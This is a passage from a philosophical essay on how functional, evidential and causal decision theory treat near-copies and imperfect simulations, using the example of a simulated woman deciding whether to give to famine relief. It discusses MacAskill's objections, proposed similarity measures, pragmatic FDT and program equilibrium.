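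The threshold is easy to calculate, because Soares and Levinstein allow an agent to be unsure which graph is correct and to average over the possibilities. Let *r* be the probability that both players run the same function, and let *q* be the probability that the twin cooperates if they do not. At the standard payoffs, the two acts are worth:

Cooperating: [r + (1 − r) × q] × $1,000,000

Defecting: (1 − r) × q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

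The terms containing *q* are the same in both lines, so cooperating is better when *r* × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, which means when *r* is above 0.001. Even under the counterfactual version, then, it is better to cooperate with a twin who is 99.8% likely to be running a different function.

At other stakes, the requirement is much stricter:

| Game | Cooperating pays when *r* exceeds |
|---|---|
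| Standard twin dilemma ($1,000 against $1,000,000) | 0.001 |
| Donation game with twenty players ($5 against $2 from each of the others) | 0.13 |
| Hofstadter's payoffs ($3 each, $1 each, or $5 and nothing) | 0.33 to 0.5, depending on *q* |
| Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs (2 each, 1 each, or 3 and 0) | 0.5 |

The fragility that Kollin describes is therefore a serious problem in the last two games, but in the first it matters only if *r* is tiny. Whether it is tiny depends on how finely one distinguishes functions. Suppose that a function has *n* features that count, and that each independently has a 99% chance of being the same in both players. Then

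r = 0.99ⁿ

With 20 features, *r* is about 0.82. It falls below 0.5 at 69 features and below 0.001 at 688. If every synapse in a brain counts as a separate feature, *r* is practically zero, and no realistic stakes are large enough to compensate.

*Logical Correlation* notes that there is no established way to estimate how closely two algorithms are connected. Some differences clearly should not count, such as the paper's example of a twin with a slightly longer fingernail. Comparing everything two agents would do in every situation is too strict, because a disagreement about chess openings would then make them different functions in a prisoner's dilemma. Comparing only their answers to the present problem is too lenient, because a machine that always cooperates gives the same answer as a thoughtful person who decides to cooperate, yet it would have cooperated even if she had decided not to.

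### When the simulation is built from the original

So far, neither approximation in the graph has been derived from the other. A simulation is different, because the simulators build it from the original. Kollin discusses a similar arrangement in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor is only a good psychologist, the agent's function and the predictor's model may be separate approximations, and the counterfactual version might recommend taking both boxes. But if the predictor models this particular agent, including the way she approximates the ideal theory, the prediction is *downstream* of her function, meaning an arrow leads from her function to the prediction. Changing her output then changes the prediction, so she should take one box.

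If the simulators made Mara by scanning the original's brain and simplifying it, a change in the original's function would usually change what Mara does, but a change in Mara's simplified function would not change the original's. The counterfactual version therefore implies that the original has some control over Mara and that Mara has none over the original. On that version, if Mara knows that she is the simulated one, she should keep her $1,000. EDT has no such one-way rule, because correlated choices are evidence about each other in both directions.

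If Mara doesn't know which of the two she is, the missing arrow matters less to her decision. She may be the original, and that is still a reason to give, as it was under CDT.

A downstream agent may still cooperate. Kollin describes a pair in which the second agent's function is the first agent's recommendations plus some noise. In a prisoner's dilemma between Mara and her original, the original might cooperate because she expects her choice to carry over to the simulation. Mara would probably reach the same conclusion, because her brain is a copy of the original's. But the reasoning is sound only for the original. If Mara learned that she was the copy and applied the counterfactual version to her own position, she would defect.

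All this assumes that simplifying a brain produces a new function. One could also say that the simulation runs the original's function imperfectly, and the physical facts may not favour either description. Suppose the simulators leave out a quirk that, one time in five, settles the original's choice as if by a fair coin toss. Otherwise she chooses as Mara does, so they match 90% of the time. Perhaps the two women share a procedure that the quirk sometimes overrides, or perhaps the quirk is part of the original's procedure and Mara runs a different one.

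The table shows what this does to the advice Mara gets if she knows that she is the copy. Giving costs her $1,000.

| How Mara describes the quirk | How much her giving raises the chance that the original gives, under FDT | Worth to Mara if she values the original's gift at $1,000,000 | Worth if she values it at $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It overrides a shared procedure | 0.8 | $800,000 | $1,600 |
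| It is part of the original's procedure | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| She is 1% confident in the first description and 99% in the second | 0.008 | $8,000 | $16 |

Under EDT, the dependence gap is 0.8 in every row as long as Mara has not foreseen her own decision, so she should give whether she values the gift at $1,000,000 or $2,000. Under FDT, if she values it at $1,000,000, a 1% chance that the women share a procedure is enough for her to give. If she values it at $2,000, she has to be more than 62.5% confident that they share one, and there may be no further facts about their brains or behaviour that could settle whether they do.

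## When two decision procedures count as the same, 2019 to 2026

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that whether two physical systems run the same procedure may not be a matter of fact. He compares an ordinary calculator with one from a foreign country that is identical except that it shows a minus sign when the ordinary one wouldn't, and omits it when the ordinary one would show it. If the minus sign means the same thing in both countries, the foreign calculator works out each sum and then reports the negative of the answer, which is a different algorithm. But if people in that country write positive numbers with a minus sign and negative numbers without one, both calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation.

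MacAskill thinks there are only two physical processes here, and that the algorithm each one runs depends on how somebody interprets its display. The same would be true of a predictor who simulates an agent, so FDT would recommend taking one box on one interpretation of the predictor's symbols and both boxes on another. He believes the problem also affects any account of when two algorithms are merely similar.

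Theories of when a physical process runs an algorithm may not help decide whether two decision procedures are the same. Most require only a mapping from the process's states to the algorithm's steps, and many such mappings usually exist, so one process counts as running many algorithms at once. Part of the American economy might happen to share the structure of an agent's decision procedure, in which case she would have to imagine a different economy too when evaluating taking both boxes.

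The example of the calculators seems to me less worrying than that of the economy. Anyone who thinks that Mara has experiences because of the computations in the simulators' machines already believes that the structure of a process determines which computation it runs, however people read its output. Changing the notation doesn't change that structure. The economy is harder to dismiss because its structure does match.

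### A predictor that improves by degrees

MacAskill's other objection concerns predictors who do not run anyone's algorithm. Suppose that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and that the predictor looks only at nationality. FDT presumably treats this as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. Soares and Levinstein accept two-boxing in their own example, where the predictor looks at eye colour. MacAskill replies that the intuition in favour of one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor made the prediction, so FDT loses much of its original motivation.

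He then imagines a physical process, something like the smoking lesion, that makes people inclined to take one box and also causes money to appear in it. FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose that the process affects the money through another agent, who examines the process and fills the box if it will make the person take only one. FDT's supporters would presumably now recommend taking one box. Intermediate cases involve agents who only partly understand what they are doing, and physical processes that gradually become more like agents. Somewhere in the series, a tiny physical change reverses FDT's recommendation.

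A reversal in a theory's advice is not necessarily a problem. EDT's advice also reverses when a predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%, but the two acts have almost the same expected value near that point, so the reversal makes little difference to the agent's expected payoff. In MacAskill's series, the forecast could be 99% accurate throughout. Under FDT, taking one box would then be worth $1,000 less than taking both just before the reversal, and $979,000 more just after it.

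As with Kollin's near-copies, an agent who is unsure where the change occurs can average over the possibilities. A chance of just over 0.1% that the predictor is of the right kind is then enough to favour taking one box. But this assumes that the change occurs at a definite point, which MacAskill denies in his first objection.

Simulations that use little compute form a series of this sort. The simulators could start with an exact copy of Mara's original and remove one detail at a time until little more than a questionnaire was left. The match rate might fall smoothly as they did this, yet FDT's original formula allows only an arrow or no arrow.

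### Why correlation can't simply fill the gap

Bentham's Bulldog restated the case in 2026 and applied it to inexact simulations. Even a very reliable predictor presumably won't run exactly the agent's algorithm. Suppose the agent's algorithm in fact returns "one box". FDT's recommendation then depends on what the predictor's slightly different algorithm would return in the impossible world where the agent's returned "both boxes". Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is clearly no fact about this, so FDT "falls silent" unless the simulation is exact. The same question arises about a brother or an almost perfect copy.

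An obvious remedy is to use ordinary probabilities. The agent would compare the money she would expect to find if she learned that her algorithm returned "one box" with the money she would expect if she learned that it returned "both". Bentham's Bulldog objects that this turns FDT into updateless EDT. If the predictor only checks for a gene that goes with taking both boxes, learning that her algorithm returns "one box" is still evidence that she lacks the gene. The revised theory therefore recommends one box, which FDT was not supposed to do. For the same reason, it would recommend not smoking in the lesion case.

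Someone might restrict the calculation to what the agent learns about *other algorithms*, since a lesion is not an algorithm. Bentham's Bulldog answers with a modified case in which the lesion is harmless, but an algorithm checks whether a person has it and, if so, damages her health and makes her more likely to smoke. Abstaining is then evidence about an algorithm's output, so under the restricted theory she should abstain.

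This is a good argument against using correlation while keeping all of FDT's distinctive advice, but it doesn't show that correlation is a bad guide. MacDermott and colleagues had already suggested updateless EDT as a substitute for FDT. Someone who agrees with them can accept the collapse, though she would have to defend her verdicts about genes and lesions, perhaps with the tickle defence.

One reply to the essay proposed a standard stricter than correlation but looser than identical code. Suppose an agent is in a red room and her twin is in a blue one, and the twin's program is written in a language that differs from hers only in swapping capital and small letters. The agent assumes that her program cooperates and works out what follows. If she exchanges "red" and "blue" throughout the record of her computation, the record is still valid. She can also prove that translating a program between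 the two languages never changes its behaviour. So if she cooperates, her twin does too. The calculators would pass a similar test.

This lets Mara ignore differences that provably have no effect. But if the simulators left out a quirk that might have changed the original's mind, she can't prove anything about what the original does, so she needs a standard that comes in degrees.

### Comparing the working as well as the answer

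*Logical Correlation* attempts such a standard for programs on a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape. Each program leaves a *trace*, the list of everything that was on the tape after each step, and the last entry is its output. For programs p₁ and p₂, the proposed distance is

D(p₁, p₂) = d(o₁, o₂) + 1 − exp(−Σ γᵏ × d(t₁[l₁ − k], t₂[l₂ − k]))

Here o₁ and o₂ are the outputs, t₁ and t₂ the traces, and l₁ and l₂ the numbers of steps. The function *d* measures how much two strings of symbols differ, for example by counting the positions where they don't match. The sum runs backwards from one step before the output (k = 1) to the start of the shorter program. The discount factor γ can give earlier steps less weight. A lower D means a closer connection.

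Suppose that each program gives a one-digit answer after two earlier tape states, and that γ is 0.5:

| Compared with the first program | Difference in answer | Differences one and two steps earlier | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same working, same answer | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Slightly different working, same answer | 0 | 1 and 0 | 0.39 |
| Very different working, same answer | 0 | 4 and 8 | 0.98 |
| Same working, opposite answer | 1 | 0 and 0 | 1 |

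The formula gets several things right. It measures similarity by degree, so a twin with a slightly longer fingernail can still count as very close. It treats the two programs symmetrically. It also distinguishes a thoughtful person who decides to cooperate from a machine that cooperates whatever happens, since they reach the same answer in different ways.

The last row of the table is a problem, however, because a difference in answers always outweighs any difference in method. A program that runs the original program and then reverses its answer, such as MacAskill's foreign calculator, therefore counts as further from the original than a program that reaches the original's answer by an unrelated method. The post concedes that the original seems to have far more control over the reversing program than over the unrelated one, and accepts the result only for the time being.

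*Logical Correlation* lists other failures of the formula. If one program is a mirror image of another, moving left wherever the other moves right, the formula treats them as very different. It compares the programs' steps without considering how those steps influence one another, and it ignores the code. It also requires running both programs first. Mara could hardly use it to decide about the famine letter, because she would need both women's finished decisions.

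A second formula is meant to measure influence. It treats the cells of the tape as players in a game and uses Shapley values, a standard way of dividing credit among players, to estimate how much each cell contributed to one digit of the output. It then rearranges one program's tape to fit the other's as closely as possible and compares their patterns of influence. This handles mirror images, but it is too permissive, because a complicated enough rearrangement can make dissimilar programs look alike. Penalising complicated rearrangements would again count against mirror images. The formula also fails if one program computes the left half of an answer first and the other starts with the right half.

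Even if the formula had none of these faults, Mara would still need a way to convert a distance of 0.39 into the dependence gap. One commenter on the post noticed that a distance also can't represent a *negative* connection. A twin who reliably did the opposite of what Mara did would be just as informative as one who did the same.

Another commenter argued that similar programs coordinate by following a third program that is identical in both, which the commenter called a "contract", rather than by controlling each other. On this view, Mara and her original could differ in many ways as long as the part that decides about the letter is the same in both.

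### Pragmatic FDT

A decision theorist who answered Bentham's Bulldog in 2026 took a similar line. The reply concedes that FDT, as its supporters have stated it, relies on impossible suppositions and an undefined notion of sameness. It proposes a *pragmatic FDT* that defines neither. The agent decides in four steps:

1. She works out which act CDT recommends and what its expected utility is. This is her default.
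2. She searches for mappings that probably hold between her own decision procedure and processes elsewhere in the world.
3. For each mapping, she finds the rule from inputs to acts that would be best if adopting it also set the matching process. She weights the result by the probability that the mapping holds. For the remaining probability, she assumes that the world ignores her choice, as CDT would.
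4. She adopts the best of these rules if it beats the default, and otherwise follows CDT.

A mapping here is a way of relabelling inputs and outputs. If *f* is the agent's procedure, *g* is the other process and φ is the relabelling, then the mapping holds when

g(φ(x)) = φ(f(x))

for every input *x* that it covers. The two calculators pass easily, because φ only has to add or remove a minus sign. Pragmatic FDT needs no further fact about which algorithm the foreign machine is "really" running.

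The American economy can be ignored in practice, because a mapping matters only if the agent can find it and gain by acting on it, and nobody has proposed a plausible mapping of that kind between the economy and a person's brain. This seems a fair answer for real decisions, but MacAskill could still ask what an agent should do if she discovered such a mapping.

According to the reply, the advice does switch suddenly, and may do so more than once. If a predictor looks only at nationality, the agent's choice doesn't affect what he sees, so she takes both boxes. If he is a shrewd judge of character, her choice and his prediction are connected, but usually too weakly for her to exploit, so she again takes both. If he runs a simulation of her, the mapping between it and her is clear, so she takes one. An agent clever enough to tell whether she is in the simulation would take one box inside it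 and both outside.

I think the weighting in the third step is a better reply to MacAskill than this survey of predictors. If the probability of a mapping rises gradually as the predictor becomes more sophisticated, the value of taking one box also rises gradually, and the advice changes where the two acts are about equally good. The agent still has to specify what the probability refers to, but she can at least test a specific claim about inputs and outputs.

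The fourth step, read literally, has a flaw. Suppose an agent is 99.9% sure that the opaque box is full, perhaps because she has always taken one box, and 99% sure that the predictor's simulation maps onto her. Under CDT, taking both boxes is worth $1,000,000. Taking one box under the mapping is worth $999,990, so she falls back on CDT and takes both. Taking both boxes has the higher value only because the CDT calculation relies on a forecast that she would take one. Valuing both acts under the same mapping fixes this, since taking both boxes is then worth $10,990.

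### How an agent could find a mapping

Pragmatic FDT relies on the methods people already use to decide whether two systems do the same job. The easiest cases are exact copies and faithful simulations, followed by identical code on different machines, then different programs for one task, such as two methods of sorting a list. Two thermostats may share no circuitry but both turn the heating on below the chosen temperature. If the agent cannot look inside a system, she can feed it varied inputs and look for one where it behaves differently from her. She can also use randomised trials to check whether a predictor's record depends on a superficial correlation.

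Under the proposal, a mapping can also be partial. Two negotiators from the same culture might match only in how they respond to a low offer, which is enough if they face a low offer. A near-copy can therefore count as sharing the relevant part of an agent's procedure even if the rest differs.

But the less a mapping has to cover, the easier it is to find. If it covers only one input and two possible outputs, any process with two outcomes will fit under some relabelling. Suppose Mara gives, a coin in another city lands heads, and φ maps "give" to "heads". Nobody would conclude that she controls the coin, because we expect that it would have landed heads even if she had kept her money. The equation does not express that expectation.

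The reply recognises the difficulty in the case of the gene, where it rejects a mapping from the agent's decision to her gene because she would have to see the gene change depending on her decision. This requirement is sensible, but Mara's original cannot meet it either, because she made her choice long ago and nobody will see it change. Pragmatic FDT would presumably let Mara rely instead on what she knows about how the simulation was built, since a faithful simulation is one of its easy cases. But it has no rule for how much she must know when the simulation is only roughly faithful.

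The proposal does remove one obstacle for Mara. Kollin's graphs implied that an original might have some control over a simplified copy while the copy had none over her. Under the proposal, any mapping between the simulation and the original is a relabelling, so it works in both directions.

### A simulation that gets only the major choices right

A participant in the debate about recreating the past imagined simulators who took care to reproduce the big decisions in people's lives and invented the rest. Suppose Mara knows that she is the copy in such a simulation. She is considering selling her house and giving the proceeds to famine relief, and she has also received the usual letter asking for $1,000.

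She thinks it 90% likely that a mapping covers decisions as large as selling a house. For the letter she puts the probability at 5%, in case the simulators were more thorough than they needed to be. With the comparison corrected as above, she should give when the probability of the mapping, multiplied by the value she places on the original's doing the same, exceeds what giving costs her:

| Decision | Cost to Mara | Value to her if the original does the same | Probability of a mapping | Expected gain | Advice |
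|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give away the value of her house | $200,000 | $400,000 | 90% | $360,000 | give |
| Answer the letter | $1,000 | $2,000 | 5% | $100 | keep |
| Answer the letter | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 5% | $50,000 | give |

A partial match is therefore enough for the house. When the stakes are lopsided, Mara can act on such a match even if she thinks it probably does not exist.

The probability in the table is easy to confuse with the match rate. If choices are evenly divided between two options and a mapping holds only half the time, the match rate is 75%, because the unrelated choices also match half the time by chance. The correct weight in that case is 50%, the same as the dependence gap.

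How the simulators got the major choices right also matters. If they copied the part of the original's brain that weighs such decisions, Mara has reason to think the mapping covers both options. If they instead had only a record that the original sold her house, and adjusted Mara's tastes until she was bound to sell hers, the matching choices don't show what the original would have done if Mara's procedure had returned the other answer. Trying varied inputs would distinguish the two methods, but Mara cannot run that test because the original died centuries ago.

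### Programs that read each other's code

The reply to Bentham's Bulldog points to a branch of game theory in which researchers had studied a related problem for two decades. Moshe Tennenholtz developed the idea of a *program equilibrium* in 2004. Each player submits a program that can read the other's code before it acts. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can submit a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both programs cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting a different one, because the other player's program would then defect.

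Requiring identical code gives a clear definition of "the same procedure", but an extra space is enough to end the cooperation. The proof-based programs of Barasz and colleagues removed this requirement in 2014. Oesterheld's simpler program, from 2019, cooperates outright with a small probability. Otherwise it simulates what the opponent would do against it and does the same. The small probability prevents two such programs from simulating each other forever. If it is 5%, a chain of simulations ends after about twenty levels on average, and both programs cooperate.

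Some programs use cruder tests. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), interviewer Daniel Filan recalls a tournament in which many entrants wrote programs that searched the opponent's code for a line that meant it would cooperate, and cooperated if they found one. Filan doubts that this quite makes sense on reflection, but thinks such tricks can be better than nothing when a program has little computing power to analyze its opponent.

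One program can run any of these tests on another, and the later tests tolerate large differences between the two. They don't measure how similar the programs are, and don't need to for this purpose. But they rely on ordinary causation, so a follower of CDT would have good reason to submit a program that uses one. The code a player submits affects what the other program does, whereas Mara has no such influence on her original.

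### Agents who are unsure which universe they are in

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed mathematical treatment of similar agents, and it does so without relying on shared code or impossible suppositions. It describes idealised learning agents that regard themselves as part of the world they are trying to predict. Such an agent considers many possible "universes", each of which specifies the agent's own policy as well as the behaviour of everything around it. The agent starts with a probability for each universe and revises these probabilities after its own actions as well as its observations.

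She evaluates an act by asking which universes are compatible with her doing it and how well she fares in them, as if the act decided which universe she lives in. She never has to suppose that a fixed function returned a different answer, because she does not know in advance which policy she is running. Meulemans and colleagues describe this as a form of EDT and think it captures some of the main intuitions behind FDT without its most problematic element.

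They also define a degree of similarity. Let π be the agent's policy and ν the environment, including any other agents. Let w be the probability she assigns before the game begins. Then

S = log [ w(π and ν) / (w(π) × w(ν)) ]

This compares the probability she gives the pair with the probability it would have if the two were unrelated. Suppose Mara thinks she is equally likely to be generous or mean, thinks the same of the original, and is 90% sure they are alike. The probability that both are generous is then 0.45, against 0.25 if they were unrelated. The ratio is 1.8, which gives a similarity, S, of about 0.85 bits. If she were already certain that both were generous, the ratio would be 1 and S would be zero. S is like the dependence gap in this respect, and unlike the match rate.

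The framework is applied to a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player cares only about the current round. The payoffs are the same as Soares and Fallenstein's: 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects. Each player initially assigns probability α to the other being an identical copy, and the remaining probability to the other's policy being drawn independently from the same range of possibilities. The players are in fact identical, but neither knows it.

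At these payoffs, cooperating is better once a player is more than 50% sure that she faces a copy. If α is lower than that, both players begin by defecting. But every round in which they act alike is evidence that they are the same. Let *m* be the probability that a policy drawn at random would have defected in every round so far. After a run of mutual defection, the probability of a copy is

α / (α + (1 − α) × m)

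This exceeds 50% when *m* is less than α / (1 − α). If α is 10%, *m* must fall below about 11%. Suppose 20% of random policies defect three times in a row and 10% defect four times in a row. The players then defect for four rounds and cooperate after that. If more than 11% of random policies *always* defect, *m* never falls far enough, and the players defect forever even though they are exact copies.

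The result therefore depends largely on the starting probabilities. Meulemans and colleagues defend a high α on grounds of simplicity, since a universe with two identical agents takes only about half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. The same reasoning favours near-copies, whose programs compress well together because they have so much in common. It would favour Mara's universe, since a description of the original's brain plus a list of the simulators' shortcuts is much shorter than descriptions of two separate brains.

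The example does not cover near-copies. Its players follow fixed policies, so a single round in which they acted differently would prove they were not identical. A richer set of starting hypotheses could include partial resemblance, and the formula for S would still apply. But S measures any connection in the agent's beliefs, whatever its source. The authors acknowledge that S could be high for an agent and an environment that are not functionally alike, so it cannot distinguish correlation with a twin from correlation with a lesion. Bentham's Bulldog would recognise this as the fallback on correlation, and the authors would agree, since they embrace EDT.

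An agent's beliefs can also keep her from testing them. Suppose Mara is convinced that giving would be a sign she lives in a terrible universe. She never gives, so she never finds out whether she is wrong. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any fixed policy in any deterministic environment, some set of beliefs makes that policy look best. Decoupled agents face this risk too, but treating one's own acts as evidence can make it worse.

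The ideal agents cannot be built because their predictions are uncomputable. They can predict one another consistently only because they all consult the same oracle, an imaginary device whose answers are fixed in advance, so part of their agreement is built in. Mara and her original have separate brains, one of them simplified to save computing power. The paper leaves open how much of the cooperation would remain if each agent had to rely on her own imperfect predictions.
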